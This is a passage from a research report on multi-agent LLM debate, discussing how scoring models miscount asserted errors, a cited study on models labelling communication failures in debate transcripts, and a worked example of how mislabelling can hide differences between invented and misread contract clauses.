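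The new scores are also uncertain because no person has checked them yet. Two Claude models scored 40 further trials of each setup. Sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 5.1 percentage points when both models had to agree that an agent had asserted the error, but raised them by 1.6 points when one model's judgment was enough. When the agents were Claude Opus 5.5, sharing lowered asserted errors from 15.6% to 1.8% in one model's scores, and another model's scores also showed a large drop.

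This problem is likely to affect studies of debate because debaters constantly repeat claims to dispute them. A skeptic that writes "the summary lists a $5 million cap, but the contract has none" would appear to have invented a cap. In the medical study by Jang and colleagues, a moderator's explanation could mention a specialist's false claim to reject it. If the scoring model counted such mentions, collaboration would look worse than it was. The count of invented clauses in the contract experiment avoids the problem because it didn't come from a scoring model.

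### Can models tell one kind of error from another?

To show that debate reduces one kind of error more than another, researchers also need to label the errors correctly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this using transcripts of failed debates. When given a whole transcript, the models labeled errors unreliably, especially when the categories were detailed. They had particular trouble when they had to follow the evidence or decide whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

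A more structured method worked much better than unaided labelling. A model first summarised each debate with supporting evidence, then matched the errors to a fixed list. Its labels agreed well with those the human annotators had settled on (F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones). The annotators agreed with each other less on detailed labels (0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on broad ones (0.82).

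Even with this method, the instructions influenced which errors the model found. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this difference to the instructions, which asked for any error in successful debates but focused on the causes of failure in failed ones.

Only 14 of the 3,211 failed debates were labelled as misreading a document or tool output, while 567 were labelled as having weak or fabricated evidence. Misreading may have been rare, since many of the tasks didn't depend on a long document. But a labelling model would have to compare the agent's reading with the source to notice a misreading, so it may have missed many cases.

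Labelling mistakes can also hide a difference between types of error. Suppose, for example, that a debate halves invented clauses from 100 to 50 and leaves misread clauses at 100. If a scoring model gives one in five of each type the wrong label, the results change as follows:

| Error | True count | Count with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 100 → 50 | 100 → 60 |
| Misread | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 |

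The debate now appears to reduce both types of error, although it affected only one. Other labelling mistakes could make a difference appear where none exists, for example if the model misses inventions more often in the longer answers that a debate produces. To estimate how often each mistake occurs, people would need to label one sample of errors from before the debate and another from after it, because the rates may differ.
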